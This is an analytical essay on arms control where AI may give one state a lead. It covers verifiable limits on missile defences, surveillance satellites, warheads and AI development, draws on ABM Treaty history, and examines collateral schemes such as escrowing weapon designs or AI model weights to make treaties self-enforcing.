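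But software alone cannot destroy a retaliatory force. The leading state would also need satellites to collect images, missiles to hit the launchers and interceptors to stop any missiles fired by the launchers that survived. Like the battleships of the 1920s, these are large and expensive, and take years to build in quantity.

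## Which weapons and sensors a treaty could limit

A treaty might not have to limit everything that a disarming strike requires. Four questions help to identify the limits worth negotiating:

- Can the other side see the weapon or sensor with its own satellites and other remote sensors?
- Can it tell military equipment from civilian equipment?
- How long is the breakout time, meaning the time from starting to violate the treaty to having a usable military advantage?
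- Would the limit help the lagging state to retaliate?

| Possible limit | Can rivals see it? | Does it differ from civilian equipment? | Breakout time | Does the limit protect retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in space | Yes | Mostly | Years | Partly |
| Interceptors on the ground | Yes | Yes, but radars have other uses | Years | Partly |
| Submarine hunting in agreed areas | Rarely | Partly | Days | Yes, in peacetime |
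| Radar satellites | Yes | No | Short once in orbit | Yes, for mobile launchers |
| Missile launchers | Silos yes, trucks less so | Yes | Years | Depends on who gives up more |
| Warheads | No | Yes | Short if warheads are in storage | Depends on who gives up more |
| AI development | Data centres yes, abilities no | No | Months | Only before the weapons exist |

### What a limit on defences would achieve

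In the example with 100 launchers, the most capable attacker destroyed each launcher with probability 0.99 and intercepted each surviving missile with probability 0.95, which gave it a 95 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. If a treaty held the interception probability to 0.20, each missile would have a 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008 chance of arriving, and the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would fall to 0.992^100, or about 45 per cent.

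| Chance of destroying each launcher | No warhead arrives: interception 0.95 | Interception 0.20 | No defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 45% | 37% |
| 0.90 | 61% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A cap on defences helps, but the attacker in the top row would still have nearly an even chance of escaping unharmed, and a 37 per cent chance even under a complete ban. If the attacker can destroy only nine launchers in ten, the cap makes escaping unharmed practically impossible. Limits on defences therefore protect retaliation best while launchers and submarines are still hard to find.

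Limiting the number of interceptors may not even keep the probability of interception down to 0.20. If only one missile survived, the United States could fire four of its 44 interceptors at it. At Pimpale's success rate of 55 per cent per interceptor, the chance that at least one would hit is about 96 per cent, assuming independent failures and no decoys. A treaty would also have to limit which areas the interceptors could defend. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit both the number of interceptors and the areas they could defend.

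### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty began as an idea in the Johnson administration in the mid-1960s. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), President Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences but feared that conservatives would punish him for limiting American defences alone. A joint limit would solve both problems and support the policy of assured destruction, which was meant to convince the Soviet Union that continuing the arms race was futile. The Soviet government agreed to talks too late for Johnson to conclude a treaty, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in May 1972.

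The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned nationwide missile defences. Each country could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each area. The areas could have a radius of no more than 150 kilometres. In 1974 the two governments reduced the allowance to one area each, and the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow while the United States chose its silos in North Dakota. Other rules closed off ways around the limits:

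- Neither side could develop, test or deploy missile defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Neither could give air-defence missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles, or transfer missile defences to other countries.
- New early warning radars had to stand along the edge of the country and face outward.
- Each side would check compliance with its own satellites and other remote sensors, without interfering with the other's or deliberately hiding anything from them.

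A joint commission would discuss suspected violations. The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

The preamble to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty said that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely. A state whose missiles can get through doesn't need to build more of them to overwhelm its opponent's defences. It also has less reason to fear that the opponent will strike first and then intercept the few missiles that survive.

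The rules on radars are the most useful precedent for dual-use sensors. A large radar can warn of an attack, track satellites or guide interceptors. The Department of State (1972) explained to Nixon that a network of radars built for other purposes could become the base for a nationwide defence. Radars at the border that faced outward would contribute little to defending the interior. The two sides also agreed to limit certain radars to three million watt-square metres (power multiplied by antenna area), with exceptions for tracking objects in space and verifying treaties. Each side could thus keep useful radars while accepting limits on features that the other could observe or estimate. Large radars take years to build, so the other side would have plenty of warning of an illegal network.

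American officials supported the treaty for conflicting reasons. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who headed the arms control agency, thought missile defences were dangerous whoever had them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a defence far better than anything the Soviets could build. They wanted twelve defence sites, but in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first two, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then began to favour strict limits, because a treaty could hold the Soviets to the number of sites Congress would pay for.

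When Congress seemed willing to fund more, the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. It later proposed an even more unequal deal, allowing the United States thousands of short-range interceptors beside its silos. Nixon concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. Laird and Packard's side still got permission to test land-based defences and research new ones. They also got the withdrawal clause, which the Soviet negotiators had considered unnecessary. Maurer concludes that the compromise worked because one group got limits immediately and the other could hope to escape them later.

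Both governments later faced accusations of breaking the treaty. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation and agreed to dismantle it. Although the admission took six years, the rule about location had worked as intended, because satellites could show where the radar was even if they could not prove what it was for.

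The American dispute was about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. Reagan officials argued that the treaty let them test some components based on new technology. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* defended this broad reading, calling the text ambiguous at best and pointing out that it treated advanced technologies differently from existing ones. An agreed statement provided for further discussion of systems "based on other physical principles". However, the treaty defined a missile defence by its function rather than its technology, and banned even the testing of space-based systems. The stricter reading has better support in the text. The new technology was not ready for serious testing anyway, and the treaty survived Reagan's presidency.

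By the late 1990s, many American critics of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty thought that missile defence technology was ready and that countries with small arsenals, such as North Korea, had become a more urgent threat. The Clinton administration tried to change the treaty to allow more defences, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, as *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records.

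The United States did not quickly build a large defence after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It now has 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, fewer than half the 100 that the treaty allowed, although the treaty would have forbidden using them to defend the whole country. Six months' notice was therefore enough for Russia, but it might not be enough for a lagging state whose rival could build satellites and interceptors much faster.

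Trachtenberg considers the treaty a failure. American officials expected it to discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but the greatest Soviet build-up of counterforce weapons came after it was signed. This shows that limiting defences does not automatically limit offence. But the treaty did keep both countries from deploying nationwide defences for thirty years. This kept the probability of interception, as used in the example, low while both sides became better at destroying each other's weapons.

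### Missile defence plans in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, against attacks from countries of any size, including Russia and China. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, has since described narrower priorities. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, will combine existing systems to protect leaders from surprise attack and the country from smaller nuclear powers. The second, due in 2035, is meant to add new technologies such as lasers. China and Russia have reason to doubt that the aims will stay narrow, because the 2026 National Defense Strategy, quoted by SpaceWar, promises to focus on ways to "cost-effectively defeat large missile barrages".

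Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. In May, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Interceptors in space account for about 60 per cent of that (*CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). The CBO assumed 7,800 of them, which could engage only ten missiles at once (TWZ, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*). Most would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. They would also have to orbit so low that the thin upper atmosphere could pull them down within five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

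The two estimates are for different systems. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies points out that the CBO had to guess how many and what kind of interceptors the Pentagon would want. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its design.

The CBO concluded that even its more expensive system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. It considered the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how capable an opponent believes the system to be and how the opponent responds, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. A lagging state would judge the system by how it performed against the missiles that survived a first strike, which is also how Pimpale judges missile defence. In the example, an attacker that destroys 90 per cent of 100 launchers leaves about ten missiles, and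 the CBO's system could engage all ten at once. A defence that is inadequate against an intact arsenal might therefore be good enough after a first strike.

Funding is the immediate obstacle. Congress provided about $24 billion for missile defence in 2025 through a special budget law. The Pentagon wanted to fund most of next year's work the same way, but Senate appropriators objected in November that relying on one-time money threatened the programme. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the appropriators offered another $9.4 billion in ordinary funding and demanded an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money already committed.

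Companies are also still developing the space interceptors. Twelve have passed ground tests in a prize competition, and flight tests should begin in 2027. In July the Space Force also ordered 36 more satellites to track missiles in flight, for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*).

### Banning interceptors in space

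*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2021) proposes that the United States, Russia and China ban the testing and deployment of space-based missile defences for fifteen years, with an option to extend the ban. Verification would not require inspectors. A useful test would require firing an interceptor from orbit at a real missile. Infrared satellites would detect the missile's launch and the premature end of its exhaust flame, and other sensors might detect debris. Radio signals between the test equipment and the ground would be suspicious even if they were encrypted. A state might hide one test, but it would need many to make the system reliable.

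Deployment would also be easy to see if the system were designed to hit missiles while their engines are burning, before they can release decoys. A state would need hundreds of armed satellites to keep some near the launch sites at all times. A system that attacked warheads later in flight would be harder to identify, because it might need only tens of satellites, and these could look like anti-satellite weapons, which the proposed treaty would allow. Acton and colleagues think the ban on testing would be the best protection against such a system.

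The proposal exempts sensors, which both sides need for early warning, but this could leave a loophole for lasers in space. Pimpale expects these lasers to be most useful for telling warheads from decoys, so that interceptors on the ground could hit the right targets. A state could therefore argue that such a laser was a sensor rather than a weapon. Pimpale also suggests that an attacker might disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as data centres. Interceptors designed to hit missiles just after launch would be much harder to disguise, and a defence large enough to matter would take three to five years to build.

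The ban would have been easier for the United States to accept in 2021. Acton and colleagues thought the United States would never deploy a meaningful defence in space, so it would give up very little. They also thought no country could launch so many interceptors quickly, but SpaceX has since begun launching more than a hundred rockets a year. The United States now has companies competing to build the interceptors and would probably demand more in return for giving them up. The flight tests would also shorten breakout time, because a state that already had a working design would only need to produce and launch it.

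Russia and China would have to offer substantial concessions. Russia might limit the unusual weapons it is developing to get around American defences, such as the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon nuclear torpedo. China might stop producing material for nuclear weapons. Acton and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating these trades among three governments would be difficult.

### Submarine patrols and radar satellites

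A treaty protecting submarines would affect the first column of the example, the chance of finding and destroying each weapon. The leading state could agree to keep its attack submarines, underwater drones and patrol aircraft out of areas where the lagging state's missile submarines operate. This would suit Russia and China, whose submarines already stay mostly in protected waters near home. The United States would gain less from an area of its own, because its submarines are safer when they can use the whole ocean.

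Such a promise is hard to check. The lagging state would have to detect quiet submarines, and accusing its rival of entering might reveal how well its sensors worked. A submarine travelling at 20 knots covers almost 900 kilometres a day, so an attacker's submarines could be back in position within a day or two. The rule would still make a surprise attack in peacetime harder, because the attacker would have to move its submarines into position first.

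Acton and colleagues propose a similar rule for early warning and communication satellites in high orbits. Each country would keep its satellites at least 700 kilometres away from the others' and give a day's notice of exceptions. An attacking satellite would need about a day to cross this distance using little fuel, or six hours if it burned as much fuel as it normally uses in a year to hold its position. In early 2021, only about seven satellites would have had to move to comply. The rule is more practical than a submarine zone because telescopes and radars can track satellites in high orbits. It would help protect the warning that leaders need to launch their missiles in time, though it would not hide any launchers.

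Limiting radar satellites would do more to protect mobile launchers, because it would lengthen the gaps between satellite passes. After ten minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 7 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After an hour, the area would be about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but longer gaps would still force an attacker to use many more warheads or to search again.

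Governments would be reluctant to give up such useful satellites, but the ABM Treaty's radar rules suggest a partial solution. A treaty could limit the number of radar satellites or the size of their antennas. It would have to count commercial satellites too, because a government could buy their images or take control of them. Even then, better software could extract more information from the permitted images. Pimpale also raises the possibility of secretly using the Starlink internet satellites for constant radar surveillance. If that were possible, a limit on dedicated radar satellites could suddenly become ineffective.

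Protecting the lagging state's right to hide may be easier. The ABM Treaty prohibited deliberate concealment that would impede verification. A similar rule for mobile missiles could prohibit the nets and decoys that keep them safe. A treaty could instead require launchers to be visible at their bases at agreed times and allow them to hide on patrol.

### Warheads and launchers

Whether a limit on nuclear forces protects retaliation depends on whose forces it reduces. In the example where interception is held to 0.20, cutting the lagging state's launchers from 100 to 50 would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 45 to 67 per cent. Increasing them to 200 would lower that chance to 20 per cent.

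Cutting the leading state's warheads has the opposite effect. Suppose one warhead destroys a launcher with probability 0.90, and two that fail independently destroy it with probability 0.99. Against 100 launchers, the attacker needs 200 warheads to reach 0.99 for each, so a limit of 100 warheads would hold it to 0.90. The limit works less well if the attacker can use accurate conventional missiles instead. A second warhead also adds little if both are aimed at the wrong place.

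Acton and colleagues would limit launchers and bombers, whether their weapons are nuclear or conventional. The United States, Russia and China would each face the same limit on their combined number of bombers, missile tubes on submarines, and land-based launchers for missiles with a range over 475 kilometres. They chose 475 kilometres so that the treaty could cover a disputed Russian missile without making Russia admit to having broken the INF Treaty. Russia says the missile has a range of 480 kilometres, while the United States says it has well over 500. The United States would also count its missile defence launchers in Europe, which Russia fears could fire cruise missiles. In return, Russia and China would accept that the treaty doesn't limit sea-launched cruise missiles, in which the United States has an advantage.

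Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but counting mobile launchers would probably require inspections, which could put the launchers' survival at risk. The proposal relied on the three countries having roughly equal totals in 2021, although the estimates for China and Russia were uncertain. China was then building at least 230 new silos, so an equal limit might now require different concessions than it would have in 2021.

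A limit on all warheads would cover weapons that earlier treaties left out. New START counted about 2,700 American and Russian warheads on long-range missiles, less than a quarter of the two countries' combined total. But satellite images cannot show what is inside storage buildings, and secrecy rules prevent inspectors from examining a warhead directly. Acton and colleagues do not think such a treaty is feasible with current verification technology. A state could also break out of the treaty quickly if it had spare warheads in storage and empty places on its missiles, because it would not have to build anything new.

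### Limiting AI development

AI development drives most of the other threats, so a limit on it could in principle slow them all. Pimpale thinks such a treaty would be considerably harder to build than one on nuclear forces. A treaty could limit how much computing power a country uses, but the military importance of an AI depends on what it can do. The same AI can also be very valuable to the economy. Like sabotage, a limit would have to come early, because running an existing model needs much less computing power than training a new one.

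The leading state would also need a reason to slow down, and Pimpale suggests that it might agree if the lagging state stopped sabotaging its AI projects. Suppose the leading state would make twelve months of progress in a year if left alone. Sabotage delays it by three months and extra security by one, leaving eight. The lagging state would make nine months if left alone, but only six when the leading state sabotages it in return.

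A deal that ended the sabotage and limited the leading state to ten months of progress a year would make both states better off. The leading state would progress faster than before, and its lead would grow by one month a year instead of two. But the leading state would refuse if sabotage and security together slowed it by only one month, or if it cared only about the size of its lead. Pimpale therefore sees little basis for this deal while sabotage remains limited.

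Neither side could easily confirm that the other was complying. Developers often struggle to explain why a training run failed, so the leading state might blame its rival for an ordinary fault. In 2024 an intern at ByteDance apparently sabotaged colleagues' training runs for months, and Pimpale expects that a government could do this with less risk of discovery. The lagging state would have trouble proving that its rival had secretly trained a better model. If it had given up its access to the rival's computers, it might also be unable to resume sabotage quickly.

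Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could restrain an AI race without a treaty. A state would have less reason to seek a dominant lead because it would expect its rivals to disable its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is limited because a state can retaliate with nuclear weapons after it has been attacked, but has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds. It therefore needs good intelligence and a clear idea of when to act, and critics of MAIM doubt that it would have either. Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than nuclear retaliation. Pimpale expects cyberattacks to cause a delay of several months, which the leading state might accept in order to stay ahead.

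Physical attacks could cause longer delays but risk starting a nuclear war. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and a missile flying towards them could look like an attack on the government. Moving data centres to remote areas would reduce this danger, but it would also make them safer for a rival to attack. The threat of sabotage is more useful as a concession to offer in negotiations than as a substitute for them.

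### Three nuclear powers and no treaty

No treaty has limited American or Russian strategic weapons since New START expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China, but the United States has not begun negotiations with Russia or China.

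On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not agree to any limits or set out steps towards them. Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop their build-up, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, which may be a sign of flexibility.

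Including China makes it much harder to agree on numbers, because no set of limits can make all three countries equal and also let one of them match the other two combined. If each may have 1,000 warheads, the United States faces a combined 2,000 from Russia and China, which increasingly cooperate. If the United States may have 2,000 to match them, Russia and China each face an opponent with twice as many warheads as they have. Limits on only the United States and Russia are also difficult, because both would hesitate to commit to a ceiling that China could reach or exceed.

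Trachtenberg adds that what deters one opponent may not deter the other, and that either might exploit a war between the United States and the other. But how many weapons the United States needs depends on what it wants to do with them. To retaliate, it needs enough submarines that neither opponent can find, and adding a second opponent does not necessarily change that number much. If it also wants to limit damage by destroying both opponents' forces, it needs more weapons whenever either builds a new silo. Equal limits are therefore much easier to reconcile with a policy of retaliation than with counterforce.

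Missile interceptors that the United States builds against North Korea could also stop Chinese missiles that survived an American strike. Russia would have less to fear from them because its nuclear force is much larger than China's. A limit on interceptors that reassured Russia might therefore be too loose for China, while one strict enough for China might prevent the United States from defending itself against North Korea.

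The Arms Control Association recommends starting with a freeze. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would stop increasing their nuclear forces and adding warheads to existing missiles while the United States and Russia negotiated a successor to New START. This would postpone the question of equality. But a freeze would keep China's force smaller than the American and Russian forces, and Beijing would have little reason to accept that if the United States could keep improving its sensors and interceptors.

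### Whether arms control must fail

Trachtenberg rejects the whole approach, arguing that Russia and China won't agree to meaningful limits because they are building up their forces to replace the international order that the United States wants to preserve. Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when countries need it least. Britain and France would readily sign treaties with the United States, for example, but it doesn't need treaties to protect itself from them. The long record of Soviet and Russian violations suggests to Trachtenberg that Moscow signs treaties to restrain the United States while violating them itself.

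The ABM Treaty is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Its limits lasted for thirty years even though Soviet and American leaders were rivals, and even though some of the American officials who supported it wanted permanent stability while others wanted time to get ahead. The Krasnoyarsk radar supports Trachtenberg's warning about cheating, but the United States found it before it could contribute to a defence. States with opposing aims can accept the same limit if each expects to be worse off without it and can detect violations in time.

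The argument is more convincing about the present. The proposals by Acton and colleagues require China to accept much more transparency and the US Senate to approve limits on missile defence, and neither looks likely soon. They acknowledge that China is the most sceptical of the three governments about arms control. If AI gives one country a growing advantage, that country will also have less to lose from a world without limits than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1972.

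Trachtenberg does support talking, which is all that the leaders promised in Shenzhen. The new dialogue could start with another proposal from Acton and colleagues, under which China, Russia and the United States would notify one another before launching space rockets, test missiles or missile defence interceptors. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, though they have gaps. China and the United States had none with each other in 2021. Notifications would make a government that relies on launch on warning less likely to mistake a test for the start of an attack, though they would not limit any weapon.

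## Ways to bind the stronger state to its promise

A treaty that both governments are glad to sign can still fail later if one of them becomes strong enough to do better without it. To last, the treaty must remain worth keeping for both sides. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, wrote that a party stops cooperating when it would gain more by stopping now than it expects to gain, in present value, by continuing. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that no higher authority can hold great powers to their promises, so treaties between them have to meet this condition at all times.

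Suppose a treaty saves the leading state 1 unit a year in arms spending and risk, and a saving next year is worth 0.9 of the same saving today. All the savings from next year on are then worth 9 units, which the state would lose by breaking the treaty. It keeps the treaty if breaking it would bring a one-time gain of 5 units, but breaks it once its growing lead has raised that gain to 10.

Patience normally makes such agreements stronger. If next year's saving were worth 0.95 of today's, the future savings would be worth 19, and even a gain of 10 would not tempt the state. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, explain why patience can have the opposite effect when power shifts. A state that wins a war eliminates its rival, so nobody is left to punish it, and a more patient state places more value on the permanent winnings. In their model, suppose two states divide an income of 1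 per period, war costs each of them 1, and one state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The states can stay at peace if next period's income is worth 0.9 of today's, but if it is worth 0.99, no way of dividing the income over time keeps the weakening state from attacking. A treaty between patient rivals may therefore need something besides the prospect of future cooperation.

### The passenger's licence

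Pimpale argues that a leading state that wants a treaty has good reason to bind itself, and adapts a thought experiment known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In the original, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down in a desert at night, and he promises the only other driver a large reward for a lift home. But he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, so he would not pay once he got home, and he lies too badly to hide this. The driver does not believe him, so the man spends the night in the desert. He would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would benefit him.

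In Pimpale's version, the stranded man can give a taxi driver his driving licence to keep until he pays. Replacing the licence would cost him more than the fare, so when he arrives he prefers to pay. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) similarly observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that textbooks list the right to be sued among a company's privileges. This right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money.

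In the earlier three-period example, the leading state could have gained by binding itself to its promise. When each state lost 0.2 from war, the lagging state attacked and the leading state got 1.3. An even split would have given the leading state 1.5, but it would have gained 0.6 by breaking the split in the second period. If it had handed over something it valued at more than 0.6, to be forfeited if it broke the split, it would have kept its word and the lagging state would have had no reason to attack. The leading state would then have gained 0.2, minus whatever it lost by making the arrangement.

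This works because the lagging state can still do damage. When war would lower each state's payoff by 2, the lagging state does not attack, and the leading state can expect a payoff of 2.1 without a treaty, so it would be foolish to bind itself to an even split. Pimpale's argument assumes the leading state already prefers a treaty, but a state that feels safe may not. Schelling thought that a country known to be close to an unbeatable surprise-attack weapon might want to renounce it, if it could find a way, because its enemy might otherwise strike while it still could.

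The licence is also a better guarantee than anything states can offer each other. If the passenger snatched it back, the driver could call the police, but no court or police force protects collateral between nuclear powers. And the passenger is no stronger at the end of the ride than at the start, whereas a leading state could sign while it needed the lagging state's consent and, a few years later, be strong enough to take back its collateral.

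### How much collateral a treaty needs

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, analyses a simple game in which one player must decide whether to trust another, who can first put up a hostage. The hostage secures the promise if the second player would lose more by forfeiting it than they could gain by cheating. This assumes that cheating is always detected.

Suppose instead that a treaty violation is worth 5 to the leading state if it stays secret and nothing if the lagging state detects it, and that the chance of detection is 0.5. Let *C* be the collateral the leading state loses on detection. A violation is then worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × *C* on average, so *C* must be at least 5 to deter it. If a larger lead doubles the gain to 10, *C* must be at least 10. For any gain *G* and detection probability *q*, the requirement is

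*C* ≥ *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

| Gain from a secret violation | Chance of detection | Collateral needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Collateral must therefore grow with the lead, possibly much faster. Pimpale expects better AI to help a state both hide violations and profit from them. If a state's lead doubles its gain from cheating and halves the chance of detection, the collateral has to rise from 5 to 30.

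The leading state also has to provide the extra collateral before the gain from cheating grows. If it has put up only 5 when the gain reaches 10, and the chance of detection is even, a secret violation is worth 2.5 on average. A treaty could count a missed payment as a violation, but that deters a state only while its rival can still respond to an open breach. If the leading state could keep its gain even after detection, the required collateral would rise to *G*/*q*, or 20 in this example.

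A state that complies can also lose its collateral if it is falsely convicted. Suppose the chance of this is 10 per cent. With a gain of 5 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the collateral must now be at least 6.25, and a compliant state expects to lose 0.625 of it. Raub's simple game implies that people would put up collateral of any value because they expect to get it back, which he finds implausible. For example, contracts that make employees repay their training costs if they leave early usually cover only part of those costs. Governments would probably be at least as cautious, so they may offer less collateral than the formula requires.

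### Hostages in earlier treaties

In antiquity, states secured treaties by handing over prominent hostages to guarantee that they would exchange prisoners or leave occupied territory, according to Faure (2021).

A late European case of using hostages to secure a promise followed the War of the Austrian Succession. In the 1748 Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, Britain agreed to return the fortress of Louisbourg, on Cape Breton Island off North America, to France. France insisted that two British noblemen stay in Paris as hostages until the British had left the island. Eagles (2018), in *Persons of Rank and Distinction*, recounts that the two men, Lord Cathcart and the Earl of Sussex, had a pleasant captivity and dined privately with Louis XV. In August 1749 France announced that it was satisfied and released them.

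The conditions were much easier than they would be in a treaty on AI and nuclear forces. Britain had promised a single action, France could see whether the garrison had left, and a year was too short for the balance of power to change much. France both held the hostages and judged whether Britain had complied, but it had little reason to cheat, since two British lords were of no use to it. The lords were also worth less to Britain than the fortress, so Britain probably had other reasons to comply, such as the return of Madras, which France had promised in the same treaty.

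The arrangement was unpopular in Britain because France gave no hostages in return. Some people doubted that it was legal, and the Duke of Newcastle, a senior minister, called it "the only disagreeable thing in the whole". The hostages secured the evacuation, but the two countries were at war again in the following decade.

Hostages fail when the holder misjudges how much they are worth to the person who gave them. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells a story from England's twelfth-century civil war. King Stephen was attacking Newbury Castle, and its commander, John Marshal, promised to surrender if no help came within three days. He gave his son William as a hostage, then used the truce to bring in supplies and soldiers. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen let William live. Killing him would have gained Stephen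 nothing, because John had already broken his promise.

### Money and other assets

A leading state could place money, gold or shares with a neutral government or bank, and a multinational panel could decide whether it had broken the treaty. The lagging state should not hold the assets itself because, as Friedman points out, a cash deposit gives its holder a reason to break the deal and keep the money. Ideally, the deposit would be something that the giver values highly but the holder has no use for.

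Forfeited money should not go to the lagging state either, since that would reward false accusations. Raub lists compensating the victim as one advantage of a hostage, but money would be poor compensation for a retaliatory force that no longer works. The panel could give the money to an unrelated cause with little loss.

A fixed sum would do little to deter the leading state from breaking its promise if AI made that state much richer. Patell and Guest make the same objection to fines. Shares in the state's own AI companies would gain value as its lead grew, but its government could cancel them because the companies are on its territory. Assets abroad are harder for the state to seize, but the country holding them will usually be much weaker and may give in to threats.

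The leading state could instead borrow enough from a third party to compensate its rival at the start. But Baliga and Sjöström note that if nobody can enforce long-term contracts, the lender has no assurance of repayment.

### Weapon designs and AI models

Pimpale prefers military technology as collateral. The leading state would put its previous generation of missile designs, or the weights of an AI model, in escrow with a third party. Weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the system. If the leading state broke the treaty, the third party would give the technology to the lagging state, which could then do serious damage even if it had fallen far behind. Pimpale wants the package to be weak enough not to encourage the lagging state to attack.

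Pimpale does not specify who would hold the package or order its release. The lagging state could keep an encrypted copy while a third country keeps the key, like the partners in Schelling's example who tear a treasure map in half. The leading state then could not destroy the package by attacking one building. But the lagging state could not check that the file contained a working design, and if experts from the third country checked it, they would learn its secrets. The lagging state would also have a strong incentive to steal the key.

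Missile designs held in escrow would lose value slowly, but the lagging state would need time to build the missiles, and the leading state would know exactly how they worked and could prepare its defences. AI weights could be in use within days but would become outdated quickly. If the leading state were seven months ahead, a model that had spent a year in escrow would be worse than the lagging state's own. The leading state would have to keep replacing the model, and if it planned to break the treaty, it could deposit a weaker one first.

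Escrowed technology also fails Friedman's test, because the lagging state would want it. If that state valued the technology at 4 and the rest of the treaty at 3, it would gain by provoking a release. It could fake evidence of a violation or harass the leading state into breaking some minor rule.

A description of how the leading state finds hidden launchers might be a better choice than a weapon. Releasing the description would deprive the leading state of a hidden capability, and would mostly help the lagging state hide its forces rather than attack. The lagging state might still want the description badly enough to provoke its release, and it would need updating as the sensors change.

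Nobody can take back released weights, and the lagging state might lose them to criminals or other governments. A third country that feared this might refuse to release them even after a clear violation, as Stephen refused to kill William. Releasing everything at once would also leave the leading state with nothing more to lose. A threat to release several smaller packages one at a time would be more credible. Schelling observed that a donor's threat to end all foreign aid may not be believable, because carrying it out would be too painful, whereas a threat to cut a little aid for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe.

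### Concessions in stages

Two states can also divide a large exchange into small ones. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to cheat, so neither wants to go first. If they take turns giving $100,000, neither risks more than that. Each person keeps whatever they have not yet given and decides for themselves whether the other has kept pace, so they don't need a bank or a court.

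Concessions between states are more dangerous when they make the recipient stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. In a version of their model, suppose a dissatisfied state holds 10 per cent of a disputed territory and has a 54 per cent chance of winning a war. Each additional percentage point of territory raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points, and war costs each side 10 per cent of the territory's value. The dissatisfied state would prefer peace only if it held about 67 per cent of the territory or more, but its opponent would fight rather than let it hold more than 64 per cent, so no single transfer can keep the peace.

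A series of small transfers can avert war. If next year's income is worth 0.9 of this year's, the opponent could raise the dissatisfied state's share to about 17 per cent in the first year and 53 per cent by the tenth, and both would always prefer this to war. However, the dissatisfied state must not be able to attack with its new strength before the next transfer. Baliga and Sjöström show that a delay in turning new resources into military power is enough to prevent such an attack. Minerals meet this condition because a state needs years to turn them into satellites and interceptors, but scrapping a missile submarine does not, because it changes the balance of power immediately.

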